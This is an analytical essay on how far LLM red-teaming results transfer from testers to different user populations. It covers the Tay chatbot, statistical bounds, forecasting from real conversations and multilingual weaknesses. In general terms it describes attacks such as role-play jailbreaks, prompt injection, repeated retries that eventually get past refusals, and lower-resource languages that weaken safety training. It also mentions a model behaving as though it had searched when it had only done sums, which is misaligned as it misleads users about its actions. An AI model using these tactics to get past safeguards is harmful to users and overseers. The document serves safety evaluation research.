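# How far red-teaming on one user population reveals failures for a different audience

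## Red-teaming, the people who do it, and the case of Tay

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system produce harmful or unwanted output in order to find its weaknesses. The term comes from military war games, in which a red team played the enemy and looked for holes in its own side's plans. Computer security later borrowed the method. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces it from there to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers now commonly red-team a model before they release it, and regulations such as the European Union's AI Act have made the practice part of official safety evaluation.

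Red-teamers write attacks in a language they know, about people and events they have heard of, and another person or a program then judges whether the model's answer was harmful. The finished system goes out to users who may write in a different language, live under different laws, be much younger, or take offence at different things. A developer who relies on the test is therefore using one group's results to predict failures for another. This may sometimes be safe, because a trick that makes a model ignore its safety training could work whoever types it. In other cases the test may miss the failures that affect the new users, because nobody in the first group would have thought to ask the questions that expose them.

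### What a red-teaming exercise consists of

A red-teaming exercise needs a system to attack, people or programs to attack it, instructions for them, a policy on what counts as harm, someone to judge the answers, and a way to report the outcome. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the organiser's choices in order: who joins the group of testers, which version of the model they get, what interface, instructions and reporting forms they receive, and how their findings become repeatable tests. Each choice affects whose experience enters the test. For example, a programming interface suits testers who can write code and send prompts by script, while a consumer app keeps the test closer to what ordinary customers do.

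The AI company Anthropic ran one of the first large red-teaming exercises on language models. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, paid crowdworkers, people who take small jobs through a website, to hold open-ended conversations with an assistant and try to make it misbehave. At each turn the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one, and at the end the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The instructions gave a few example topics but let workers come up with their own. The researchers chose not to define "harmful", which they considered a complex and subjective concept, so the same group of workers wrote the attacks, decided what counted as harmful and judged the results.

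Researchers at Google DeepMind kept these roles apart in *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024). They started from a written content safety policy, and a program generated each attacker's instructions from a template. The instructions specified the rule to break, how aggressively to attack and what kind of use to imitate. For the rules on hate speech and stereotypes, they also specified a demographic group to target. Attackers chose their own topic. Two annotators (people who judge whether an answer is harmful, also called raters) scored each conversation on a four-point scale and wrote down their reasons. If their scores differed by two or more points, a third person read both sets of reasons and gave a further judgement. Medical professionals judged the medical conversations, and members of the targeted group normally judged the hateful ones. The exercise produced 8,360 conversations,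 all in English.

A red-teaming exercise may give its organiser a list of failure modes, which are kinds of situation in which the system reliably goes wrong. For example, Weidinger and colleagues found in an exploratory analysis that their model produced stereotypes more readily about some groups of non-white women than about white men. More often the result is an attack success rate, the share of adversarial prompts that draw an answer the judge considers harmful. If 520 prompts draw 22 such answers, the rate is 4.2%.

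In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) used an automated attack to run the 520 English prompts in AdvBench, a widely reused collection, against two versions of Meta's Llama model. Wan labelled every answer by hand and counted 22 harmful ones from Llama 2 and 26 from Llama 3, a difference well within chance. The team then gave the same answers to eight automated evaluators, some of them automated judges, meaning language models used in place of an annotator. One classifier flagged 4.4% of Llama 2's answers and 1.9% of Llama 3's, while OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 3.5% and 7.7%. A researcher using the classifier would have reported that Llama 3 was safer, and one using the moderation tool would have reported the opposite. Part of the gap was error, since the moderation tool flagged refusals that mentioned bombs.

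An automated judge still depends on the people who wrote its prompt or labelled the examples from which it learned. Researchers seldom revisit those choices. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 66 reported an attack success rate, but only five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the evaluator. Human judges are limited by what they know. Wan and colleagues noticed that a labeller who can program can tell whether a piece of harmful code would run, but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country.

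The tested population is the people whose language, provocations and judgements shaped the test. They may belong to more than one group. For example, attackers in one country may work under a policy from a head office in another, and the judge's training examples may have come from a third. The target population is the people who will use the deployed system. A difference between the conditions of the test and the conditions of use is called distribution shift, which has its own formal theory.

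Weidinger and colleagues show how widely the subjects of red-teaming can differ from those of users' complaints. They took just under 4,000 conversations from each of three red-teaming exercises: their own at DeepMind, Anthropic's, and a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON. They added 3,165 conversations that real users of a chatbot had flagged because it behaved in some undesired way, then sorted the whole collection by subject. Requests for advice and recommendations made up 30% of the flagged conversations and less than 2% of those from each exercise. Another cluster, on software and image analysis, held 426 flagged conversations and only 12 from the three exercises combined. These figures overstate the danger somewhat, because users can flag an answer for being useless, and the DeepMind testers could not upload documents as real users often can. Still, most of the flagged conversations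 fell outside the subjects on which the testers had spent most of their effort, such as crime, passwords and racial insult.

### Who has done the work

Few organisers of early red-teaming published anything about their testers, but Anthropic did. Its 2022 red team consisted of 324 crowdworkers based in the United States, 115 of whom answered a demographic survey. Ganguli and colleagues report that about four-fifths of the respondents described themselves as white, which is close to the national share. The respondents were less typical in other respects. Close to two-thirds had a college degree, about twice the national proportion, only one identified as Hispanic, Latino or Spanish, and none were between 18 and 24.

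The survey missed almost two-thirds of the workers, who may have included younger people. But roughly 50 of the 324 workers produced about 80% of the attacks. Because workers were paid per set of conversations, some saved time with a template, asking again and again for an insulting term that began with a certain letter and referred to a certain group. Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, found a type of attack that was missing from the published data: they asked the model to play a malevolent character, and it did. This suggests that changing the attackers can change the findings, though only a controlled experiment can show how much of the difference is due to who the attackers are.

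For GPT-4, OpenAI switched from crowdworkers to specialists, and from August 2022 it recruited more than 50 experts in fields including chemistry, nuclear risk, law and education. OpenAI admitted in its *GPT-4 System Card*, a public account of the model's risks, that these experts typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that their selection had probably influenced which risks they noticed and how they probed the model's politics and values. But Roya Pakzad, a technology and human rights researcher, tested the model in Farsi as well as English, the Financial Times (2023) reported. The group also had one African member, the Nairobi lawyer Boru Gollu, who recalled that the model at one point "acted like a white person talking to me", according to Information Age's *Capability testing of GPT-4 revealed, as EU regulatory pressure persists*. A single tester can reveal such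 a problem, but nobody could estimate from his account how often Kenyan users would encounter it, or know what else a second Kenyan tester would have found.

Later teams were broader. OpenAI worked with more than 100 external red-teamers on GPT-4o, released in 2024. The *GPT-4o System Card* reports that they spoke 45 languages and represented 29 countries. This group was considerably broader than the one for GPT-4, but with so few people, many of the languages can have had only a handful of speakers. Deliberate recruitment also has limits. Weidinger and colleagues tried to recruit testers evenly by gender and ethnicity but fell short of their targets for non-binary people and for Asian and Hispanic men.

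By 2025, red-teamers had come to include hired experts, contractors from outsourcing firms, gig workers paid by the task, and unpaid volunteers (Zhang, Suh and colleagues, 2025, *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*). Others compete for prizes. In October 2026, the security company Gray Swan relaunched its public contest with $300,000 for people who find ways to break the models of leading AI companies (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Prize contests tend to attract people who are good at breaking models and have time to spare, and there is no particular reason to expect them to resemble a product's customers.

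Organisers sometimes ask testers to imitate the customers instead. *Meta posed as teens to test rival AI chatbots* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a WIRED investigation, which reported that hundreds of contractors on a Meta project posed as teenagers to see how rival chatbots handled suicide, drugs and sex. This method tests the chatbots only against the contractors' idea of how teenagers behave.

Most employees who red-team inside companies have limited proficiency in linguistic, sociocultural, historical, legal or ethical matters, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025). The way managers assign the work can also skew the group over time. One interviewee in *Organization Matters* (2025) described how managers had replaced men with women on a team that tested for AI pornography, until women did all of the testing. This is one person's account of one workplace, but it suggests that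 the makeup of a company's testers may change from year to year even if its recruitment policy does not.

Many researchers reuse prompts that somebody else wrote instead of recruiting attackers. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, citing earlier research, note that the institutions that build these datasets are overwhelmingly in the Global North and that most of the prompts are in English. A team that reuses the prompts also relies on the population that wrote them, and may not know who those people were. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners who design and evaluate red-teaming datasets, and concluded that the way practitioners think about risk leads them to overlook the context of use and the particular user.

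Programs do a growing share of red-teaming. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to attack the company's other models, mainly by prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material the system reads or receives. In one comparison, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, against 13% for human red-teamers. It also discovered a new class of attack. But people designed its training scenarios and specified what the attacker controlled and what counted as success in each, so it is less clear that such a program would find a harm its makers had never considered. OpenAI planned to continue human and third-party red-teaming alongside it.

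A more direct way to reach real users is to take test material from them. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company drew some of its difficult test requests for GPT-6 Astra from its live service and others from human red-teamers. The live-service requests come from people who already use the product, which helps greatly when the next release is for the same people. A company entering a new country or age group has no such requests from its new audience.

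### Tay

Microsoft's chatbot Tay predates these exercises, but it remains a useful case because the company built it partly to learn whether a success with one population would repeat with another.

XiaoIce, a chatbot that Microsoft released in China in 2014, was a success. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research arm, wrote in a blog post of 25 March 2016 that some 40 million people were using it. That figure may be too high, since *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) reported that XiaoIce had 40 million followers on the social network Weibo, of whom 15 million chatted with it. People turned to XiaoIce after heartbreak or losing a job, and often told it that they loved it. Lee wrote that this experience led Microsoft to ask whether such a bot would be as captivating in a "radically different cultural environment".

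Tay was the first attempt to answer that question. Microsoft designed it to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. Anthropic's survey six years later had no respondents from that age group. According to Lee, the developers built in a lot of filtering, ran user studies with "diverse user groups" and stress-tested the bot under a variety of conditions. Microsoft therefore had two reasons for confidence, each based on different people. Millions of Chinese users had talked to XiaoIce without a comparable scandal, and an unspecified set of participants had tried Tay itself.

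Microsoft put Tay on Twitter and several other apps on Wednesday 23 March 2016. The bot's website carried the line "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", quoted in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Within 24 hours a number of users, many of them from the message boards 4chan and 8chan, had begun feeding it offensive material. Tay first repeated what people wrote, then generated racist, sexist and Holocaust-denying messages of its own, some aimed at real individuals. Microsoft took it offline. On the Thursday a spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills" in a statement to eWeek (*Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*). Lee apologised the next day, writing that the company had prepared for many types of abuse but had made a "critical oversight for this specific attack", without saying what the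 oversight was.

XiaoIce had run for well over a year among Chinese users, and Tay lasted about a day among Americans. More than the audience had changed, so this contrast alone doesn't show that test results from one audience failed to apply to another.

XiaoIce and Tay also differed in their platforms and moderation. Vanian pointed out that XiaoIce learned its language from a heavily censored web, and that the authorities would probably have shut down anyone who tried to draw it into offensive talk. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* includes a related suggestion from the technology journalist Peter Bright that users in China restrain themselves for fear of losing their accounts, and that nobody could have taught XiaoIce about the Tiananmen Square massacre because the censors would have deleted the messages. If they are right, XiaoIce may have had much the same weakness as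 Tay, but nobody was in a position to exploit it. Both explanations are conjectures that neither writer had tested. The two bots were also held to different standards, since a chatbot that discussed Tiananmen freely would have counted as a failure on Weibo, while few people on Twitter would have complained.

Because Tay learned from its users and repeated them, a small number of hostile people could change what it said in public to everyone else. Many later systems do not work this way. José Hernández-Orallo, one of GPT-4's red-teamers, described that model to the Financial Times as "frozen", meaning that it no longer learned. A user who sends such a model abuse may get abuse back, but does not teach it to insult the next person. This difference is reason enough to be careful about applying the lesson of Tay to present-day chatbots.

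It is hard to attribute the attack on Tay to a cultural difference. The attackers were an organised group who had come to break the bot, and reports at the time identified them by the message boards they used, without counting how many were American or under 25. Some may have belonged to Microsoft's intended audience, while others may have joined in only because the platform was open to anyone. Their behaviour is therefore weak evidence of what would have happened if Tay had met only the young people it was designed for.

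Some experienced chatbot designers outside Microsoft thought the makers should have anticipated and prevented the takeover. On this view, the testers had not attacked Tay hard enough, and a few determined testers of almost any background might have found the weakness. A user study can include many kinds of people and still include nobody who wants the product to fail. Lee's short account of the preparations does not describe how the stress tests worked or who carried them out, so this explanation could be right.

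To separate these explanations, Microsoft would have had to vary one factor at a time. It could have shown Tay to young Americans on a moderated platform with the learning switched off, or let an organised group of Chinese speakers attack XiaoIce without censorship. Nobody ran either trial. Tay was one bot, withdrawn after one attack, so its case gives us reason to ask whether a result from one population holds for another, but not enough evidence to answer.

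## Why a test result belongs to the population it came from

Tay's users, its platform and the standard people held it to all differed from XiaoIce's, so nobody could work out which difference mattered. A short formula separates two of these factors, what users send and how they judge the answers. A developer can use it to calculate how tightly a test on one group bounds the failure rate in another, and to recognise when the test sets no bound.

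### What a failure rate consists of

Let x stand for anything a user might send to the system, together with the conversation that led up to it. For a group of users g, let p_g(x) be the share of the group's inputs that are x. Let h_g(x) be the chance that the system gives an answer to x which members of the group would judge harmful. The group's failure rate is the average of h_g over everything its members send:

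F_g = Σ p_g(x) h_g(x)

The sum runs over all possible inputs. F differs between groups even when they use the same system, because some people send inputs that others never would, and people disagree about which answers are acceptable.

An attack success rate estimates such a sum for the red-teamers' prompts and the judge's standards. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, compare it to the survival rate in a medical trial, which describes the patients who took part. A doctor who applies that rate to other patients is making an inference about a wider population. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that red-teamers who report a rate should likewise specify the population behind it by stating which harmful goals the attackers pursue and how often, exactly what counts as success, and the conditions the attackers work under. Red-teaming research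 largely lacks such specifications.

Now call the tested population S, for source, and the target population T. Suppose for a moment that the target users sent their own inputs but the tested population judged the answers. The failure rate would be Σ p_T h_S. Adding and subtracting this quantity splits the gap between the two groups:

F_T − F_S = Σ (p_T − p_S) h_S + Σ p_T (h_T − h_S)

The sum containing p_T − p_S is the effect of covariate shift, a difference in what the two populations send. The sum containing h_T − h_S is the effect of concept shift, a difference in how they judge the same answers.

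Suppose testers send 95% general requests, which fail 0.1% of the time, and 5% health questions, which fail 4% of the time by the testers' standards. Their overall failure rate is about 0.3%. The target users send 60% general requests and 40% health questions, and they judge health answers more strictly, finding 6% of them harmful. Their overall failure rate is about 2.5%. Covariate shift (the different mix of requests) accounts for 1.4 percentage points of the 2.2-point increase, and concept shift (the stricter standard) accounts for 0.8.

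The split depends on whose inputs the developer uses to measure the disagreement. Suppose the developer recruits judges from the target population but shows them only the original test conversations. Health questions make up 5% of those, so the judges' stricter standard raises the measured rate by only 0.1 points. The two groups disagree about a subject the testers seldom raised, but the developer might conclude from this small difference that they agree almost completely.

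In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) proved a related result for classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into classes. A classifier's error rate on new data is at most the sum of its error rate on the old data, a measure of how much the old and new inputs differ, and the average disagreement between the old and new labels. They expected the disagreement to be small. This is reasonable for spam filtering, one of their examples, because two people may receive very different emails but mostly agree on which are spam. People agree less about harm. Even within one red-teaming exercise, Weidinger and colleagues found that members of a targeted group flagged hateful conversations more often than outsiders did.

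Ben-David and colleagues also showed how to estimate the difference in inputs without any labels. A developer trains a program to guess which group each input came from. If the program does barely better than chance, the two groups' inputs are similar in the respects that this kind of program can detect. The method takes little effort because it needs only a sample of prompts from each group, but it doesn't measure the groups' norms.

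The judge's errors can also make the reported failure rate differ from the true one. If the true rate is α, and the judge flags a share TPR of the harmful answers and a share FPR of the harmless ones, the reported rate will on average be TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both fail 50% of the time. The judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly, yet it reports a failure rate of 60% for the first and 46% for the second, because it flags more harmless answers from the first and misses more harmful answers from the second. The same can happen when one system is tested with two groups of users. A judge trained on one group's conversations may make different errors on the other's, and a developer could mistake the resulting gap in reported rates for a real difference in safety.

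### Reweighting a test for new users

When the two groups share their norms, the developer only has to correct for the mix of inputs. Multiplying each test result by the ratio

w(x) = p_T(x) / p_S(x)

turns the tested rate into the target rate, because p_S(x) × w(x) is simply p_T(x). This ratio is the importance weight, which measures how much more common an input is in the target population than in the test. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) traces the formal treatment of covariate shift to a paper by Shimodaira in 2000. In the invented example, health questions have a weight of 8 and general requests a weight of 0.63. Applying these to the test results gives 1.7%, which is what the target users would experience if they judged as the testers did.

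Demographers were making similar adjustments a century ago, and Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, asked what justifies them. They imagine a medical trial in Los Angeles whose organisers want to know the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older. The natural method is to average the trial's effects for each age group, weighted by New York's age distribution. This works if people of the same age respond alike in both cities. But suppose the researchers recorded language proficiency instead of age. If New Yorkers only acquire language skills earlier, the two cities may have identical age distributions, and the original result applies without correction. If New Yorkers are older, the correction may be necessary. The recorded data can look the same in both cases, so researchers must know why the populations differ to choose the right formula.

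Almost every prompt is unique, so nobody can estimate how common one exact conversation is in each population. In practice, a developer would weight categories such as subject, language or type of task. This assumes that the system fails equally often for both groups within each category. That would be a poor assumption for "diet advice" if the testers were adults asking about cholesterol and the new users were teenagers asking how to stop eating. Finer categories make the assumption more plausible but leave fewer test conversations in each.

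Large weights also make the estimate unstable. In a test of 3,000 prompts, one failure on a prompt with a weight of 23 raises the estimated target rate by almost 0.8 percentage points, while a failure on a prompt with a weight of 0.1 hardly changes it, so the result may depend on a few conversations. *Stratified Learning* (2021) cites earlier work showing that weighting can reduce bias while greatly increasing variance, and that predictions become unreliable when weights are large. Shimodaira proposed raising each weight to a power between 0 and 1. This makes the weights less extreme and the estimate more stable, but it also weakens the correction.

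### A test with no failures

Sometimes a developer cannot estimate every weight but can defend an upper limit on them. Suppose no input is more than w times as common among the target users as in the test, and both groups share their norms. Then p_T(x) is at most w × p_S(x) for every x, and adding up the inputs gives

F_T ≤ w × F_S

The developer also needs a value for F_S. If the testers found no failures, the estimate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. The usual solution, which comes from medicine, is to calculate an upper limit. If the true rate is F, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − F)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for F gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives for small trials. Unless n is very small, this is close to 3/n, so the method is called the "rule of three". *Exploring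 the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that drug safety specialists use the rule to calculate an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no trial participant had. It adds that the rule's inventor is unknown, but medical writers were discussing it by 1975.

After 3,000 representative tests without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the tested population's failure rate is below about 0.1%. If w is 20, the limit for the target population is about 2%.

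The limit is higher for the target users because few of the tests may be relevant to them. Inputs that are 20 times as common among the target users as in the test can make up at most 5% of the test, because 20 times any larger share would exceed 100%. In the worst case, the target users send only these inputs, so about 150 of the 3,000 tests are relevant to them, and the rule of three for 150 tests gives a limit of 2%. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the developer would need to run either 60,000 tests of the original kind or 3,000 drawn from the target users, without a failure in either case.

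*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates expected failures by multiplying the failure probability by the number of queries. For a million requests, an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure probability allows up to 1,000 expected failures, and a limit of 2% allows up to 20,000. The true figures may be far lower.

The rule of three assumes independent, representative trials, and red-teaming data often violate both conditions. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference* collected 9,000 answers per model from the same 90 prompts. Repetition gives a precise estimate of how often a model fails on those prompts, but it doesn't make them a better sample of what people ask. Even if all 9,000 answers were safe, they would not justify an upper limit of 3/9,000 on the failure rate for any population of users.

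Drug safety specialists also apply the rule separately to groups such as women or older patients. A developer who did the same might find very little evidence about some users, even if the overall result was reassuring. If 30 of the 3,000 tests were in Swahili, for example, the upper limit on their failure rate would be about 10%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see a report of zero events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. The same question applies to red-teaming, because a judge who cannot recognise a harmful answer will also report zero.

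### Inputs that no tester tried

The bound fails when the target users send an input that could not occur in the test. For such an input p_S(x) is zero, so no finite weight exists and reweighting cannot help. This problem is called missing support. *Nearest Neighbor-based Importance Weighting* (2021) describes the extreme case, in which two populations have nothing in common and no known link. Researchers then generally cannot learn anything about one from the other.

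Partial overlap is more common. If a share m of the target's inputs has no counterpart in the test, the developer can still apply the bound to the rest, but for the missing share the only certain limit is that all of it might fail:

F_T ≤ w × F_S + m

If 19% of the target users' inputs were missing, the limit of 2% would become 21%.

Weidinger and colleagues grouped red-team and user-flagged conversations by subject, and the resulting clusters suggest how large weights and gaps may be in practice. The table compares the flagged conversations with those from the team's own exercise at DeepMind. The ratio is an importance weight if we treat the flagged conversations as the target population.

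| Subject | Share of 3,165 user-flagged conversations | Share of 3,976 red-team conversations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 30.1% (954) | 1.3% (52) | 23 |
| Image analysis and software | 13.5% (426) | 0% (0) | none |
| Refusals and AI training | 11.0% (347) | 0.9% (35) | 12 |
| System unable to respond | 5.3% (168) | 0% (0) | none |
| Medical questions and wellness | 3.9% (124) | 14.2% (564) | 0.28 |
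| Gender and race bias, women | 2.1% (65) | 25.5% (1,013) | 0.08 |
| Racism | 1.7% (54) | 16.2% (645) | 0.11 |

Advice-seeking conversations have a weight of about 23, so the limit of w = 20 in the example above was reasonable. Even if the system had handled all 52 of the team's advice conversations perfectly, the upper limit on the failure rate would be almost 6% by the rule of three, on a subject that made up nearly a third of the flagged conversations. Combining the data with the two other red-teaming exercises, by Anthropic and at DEF CON, would not have helped, because advice was even rarer in those. The weight for all three together is about 40.

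Two clusters, one on image analysis and software and one in which the system was unable to respond, together contain 594 flagged conversations (19% of the total) and none from the DeepMind exercise. This absence does not quite prove missing support, because the researchers clustered only a random selection of the exercise's 8,360 conversations, which could easily have missed a subject that made up less than about 0.08% of the whole. The weight for such a subject would be finite but at least 250, which is little better in practice than an infinite weight.

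The testers could not have conversations about uploaded images or documents, because their interface did not accept uploads. To cover those conversations, the organisers would have had to give the testers the features that real users had, since even better-recruited testers could not have uploaded anything.

These ratios are only rough guides to the true weights, because flagged conversations are not a representative sample of all use. If users flag advice conversations twice as often as other conversations, for example, advice makes up only about 18% of what they send, and the weight falls from 23 to about 14. By contrast, flags probably understate the malicious use that red-teamers are trying to uncover, because someone who asks for help with a crime and gets it has no reason to flag the conversation.

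The clusters are also imperfect. A program converted each conversation into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and grouped conversations whose numbers were close. Weidinger and colleagues caution that embeddings may pick up differences in style, both between models and between red-teamers and ordinary users, so some of the apparent difference in subject may be a difference in phrasing. The cluster of conversations in which the system was unable to respond is especially doubtful. Its label describes the system's behaviour rather than the user's request, and the researchers' reviewers initially disagreed on it and one other cluster. A team looking for hate speech would also have had little reason to record an unhelpful answer as a failure. The evidence is strongest for advice and for image analysis and software, where the gap is very large and the instructions or the interface provide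 an obvious explanation.

### Finding failures and estimating how common they are

A red-teamer who finds one input that reliably makes the system produce a dangerous answer has shown that the failure exists. The red-teamer needs no statistics to show this and does not have to resemble the eventual users. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red-teaming an "existence proof" and exempt it from most of their criticism. The developer still has to ask whether the target users would send a similar input and whether they would object to the answer, but can start repairing the system at once.

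Estimating how common a failure is requires a sample, and good red-teamers do not sample at random. They abandon approaches that don't produce failures, and pursue and vary those that do. This is a sensible way to search, but it concentrates their prompts on inputs with a high h, which makes the resulting failure rate hard to interpret.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-5's behavior on one of OpenAI's standard tests with its behavior in actual use. The test consists of real users' prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. GPT-5 produced harassing content in response to 24.1% of the relevant test prompts, but in only 32 of every 100,000 replies in actual use. The test rate is about 750 times the rate in actual use, although both sets of prompts came from OpenAI's users.

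Such tests may also mislead a developer about whether a new model is an improvement. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the rate of unsafe answers about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the selected prompts but fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 replies in actual use. For extremism, neither model gave unsafe answers to the selected prompts, so the test missed an increase in actual use from 0.1 to 2 per 100,000 replies, though both of these rates are tiny.

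A related problem is estimating how much the testers have missed. The standard method is the Good–Turing estimator, which I. J. Good published in 1953. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) traces it to wartime codebreaking at Bletchley Park, where Good worked with Alan Turing. If a team has recorded n failures, and s kinds of failure have occurred exactly once, the estimated chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is s/n. For example, if 40 of 400 recorded failures are the only ones of their kind, the estimate is 10%. A team that keeps finding one-off failures has probably not seen every kind.

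The estimated chance that the next failure will be of a new kind applies to further draws from the distribution that produced the sample. For n independent draws, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) bounds the estimate's error at 1/n + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/n), with probability 1 − γ. At 95% confidence, the bound is about 9 percentage points for 3,000 draws and less than 2 for 100,000. It offers no guarantee when the next failure comes from a different group of users. If testers had seen every kind of failure in their sample at least twice, their estimate would be zero, but the first new user to upload an image could still encounter a kind of failure the testers had never seen.

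*Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) makes the same point about ordinary software. Engineers already apply s/n to fuzzing, in which one program sends a huge number of random inputs to another to try to crash it. The result describes what the fuzzer is likely to find next. The same formula, applied to reports from beta testers, describes what users are likely to encounter, provided the testers are a fair sample of users. Likewise, a low s/n for an automated red-teamer means that the red-teamer has found nearly all the failures it can, but is not evidence about the failures people will find.

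They present s/n as a conservative upper bound, but developers should treat it as a good estimate because it often falls below the true figure. In their simulation of 20 equally common defects, s/n after 25 reports averaged 29.3%, slightly above the true 27.7%, but it reached or exceeded the true figure in only 53% of individual samples.

The number of times each failure appears also has to reflect how often people encounter it. A public list with one entry per defect cannot be used in this way, because s/n is 100% however thorough the search was. Red-teaming data can have the opposite fault. In Anthropic's 2022 exercise, some workers used the same template repeatedly. This adds to n without adding new kinds of failure, so it would make the search look more complete than it was.

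### Forecasting from real conversations

If a result is valid only for the population it came from, the obvious remedy is to test on conversations from the intended users. Williams and colleagues tried this with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had a new model write the next reply. An automated judge counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies. After the new model's release, the same judge examined real conversations with it, so the researchers could check how well the earlier counts had predicted its behaviour.

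In 13 cases, both the replayed conversations and a test made up of prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved gave a prediction, and the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replayed conversations got the direction right in 12 of these cases (92%), and the selected prompts in 7 (54%), about what chance would give. Thirteen cases are not many, but the result fits the theory, since the replayed conversations were a random sample and the selected prompts were not.

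The forecasts of exact rates were weaker. For GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The worst forecast, which was 21 times too low, was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as though it had searched for something. Most of the largest errors arose because the test environment did not accurately reproduce the real one, not because users had changed what they asked.

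The researchers separated these causes by having one model reply to conversations from two periods. Changing only the period altered the rates by a factor of at most about 2.5. This directly measures the effect of covariate shift, and the result is fairly encouraging. However, the two populations were very similar, since both used the same product and were only a few months apart.

A harder trial used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who received free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their chats. Forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They were right 64% of the time about which of two models would behave better. Data from an earlier, differently recruited group therefore gave useful but noticeably less accurate forecasts. The trial could not measure concept shift, because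 the same automated judge assessed every conversation. Williams and colleagues stress that their forecasts apply only to the kind of traffic they sampled, which excluded business customers and conversations with attached files, among others.

Even a representative sample can miss rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a method for extrapolating from a small sample to a much larger one. For each test query, the method estimates the probability that the model will misbehave, even if it has not done so yet. The highest probabilities in a sample tend to grow predictably as the sample gets larger, so a line fitted to the top ten can forecast the highest probability in a much larger set. Forecasts of the risk among 90,000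 queries, made from only 900, were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time.

Jones and colleagues state that they assume the test queries and the later queries come from the same distribution. In their experiments on dangerous chemicals and biological agents, a version of Claude wrote both the test queries and the queries that stood in for the public's. The results are good evidence that a small test can forecast a larger number of similar queries, but not that it can forecast what different people will ask.

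### When users respond to the system

All these calculations treat p_T as fixed, but hostile users change it on purpose. Suppose a certain prompt makes up one in a million inputs during a representative test and succeeds half the time. It contributes almost nothing to the failure rate, and the testers may never see it. If somebody posts it on a message board and it grows to 1% of all inputs, its weight w becomes 10,000 and it adds half a percentage point to the failure rate. Something like this happened to Tay within a day. A developer cannot rely on any fixed value of w against users who search for weaknesses and share them.

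Resending the same prompt has a similar effect. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. They also took 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier study and sent them, without any special trick, to a version of Llama 2 that the study had ranked among the safest models. With 50 attempts per prompt and a setting that made the answers more varied, 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once, although the researchers note that answering some of them would not have been harmful. Two populations could therefore send the same questions and share the same norms, yet differ greatly in how many people obtain a harmful answer, because people in one population retry more often after a refusal.

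## What changes when only the language changes

An English test contains no Somali prompts, so it misses nearly everything a Somali-speaking user might write, and reweighting cannot fill the gap. The cheapest remedy is direct translation, which puts each test prompt into another language without changing the people, places or laws it mentions. The developer can then attribute any increase in failures to the language if the translation kept the meaning and the judge is equally accurate in both languages, but often one of these conditions is not met.

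### Why refusals weaken

Models learn from training examples to refuse harmful requests, and most of those examples are in English. Safety training in other languages is rare and covers only a few that have plenty of available text, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers.

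The way models read text may add to the problem. A tokeniser first splits the text into short pieces. Common English words usually stay whole, while words from a language that was rare in the tokeniser's own data break into many fragments. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) points out that this splitting works badly with variant spellings and mixed scripts. The extra fragments also make texts longer, so a program with a short input limit may cut off the end. This can affect the judge as well as the model. In *AfriGuard* (2026), a test in ten African languages, measured refusal rates rose when the researchers replaced a standard evaluator with their own, possibly because theirs could read longer texts.

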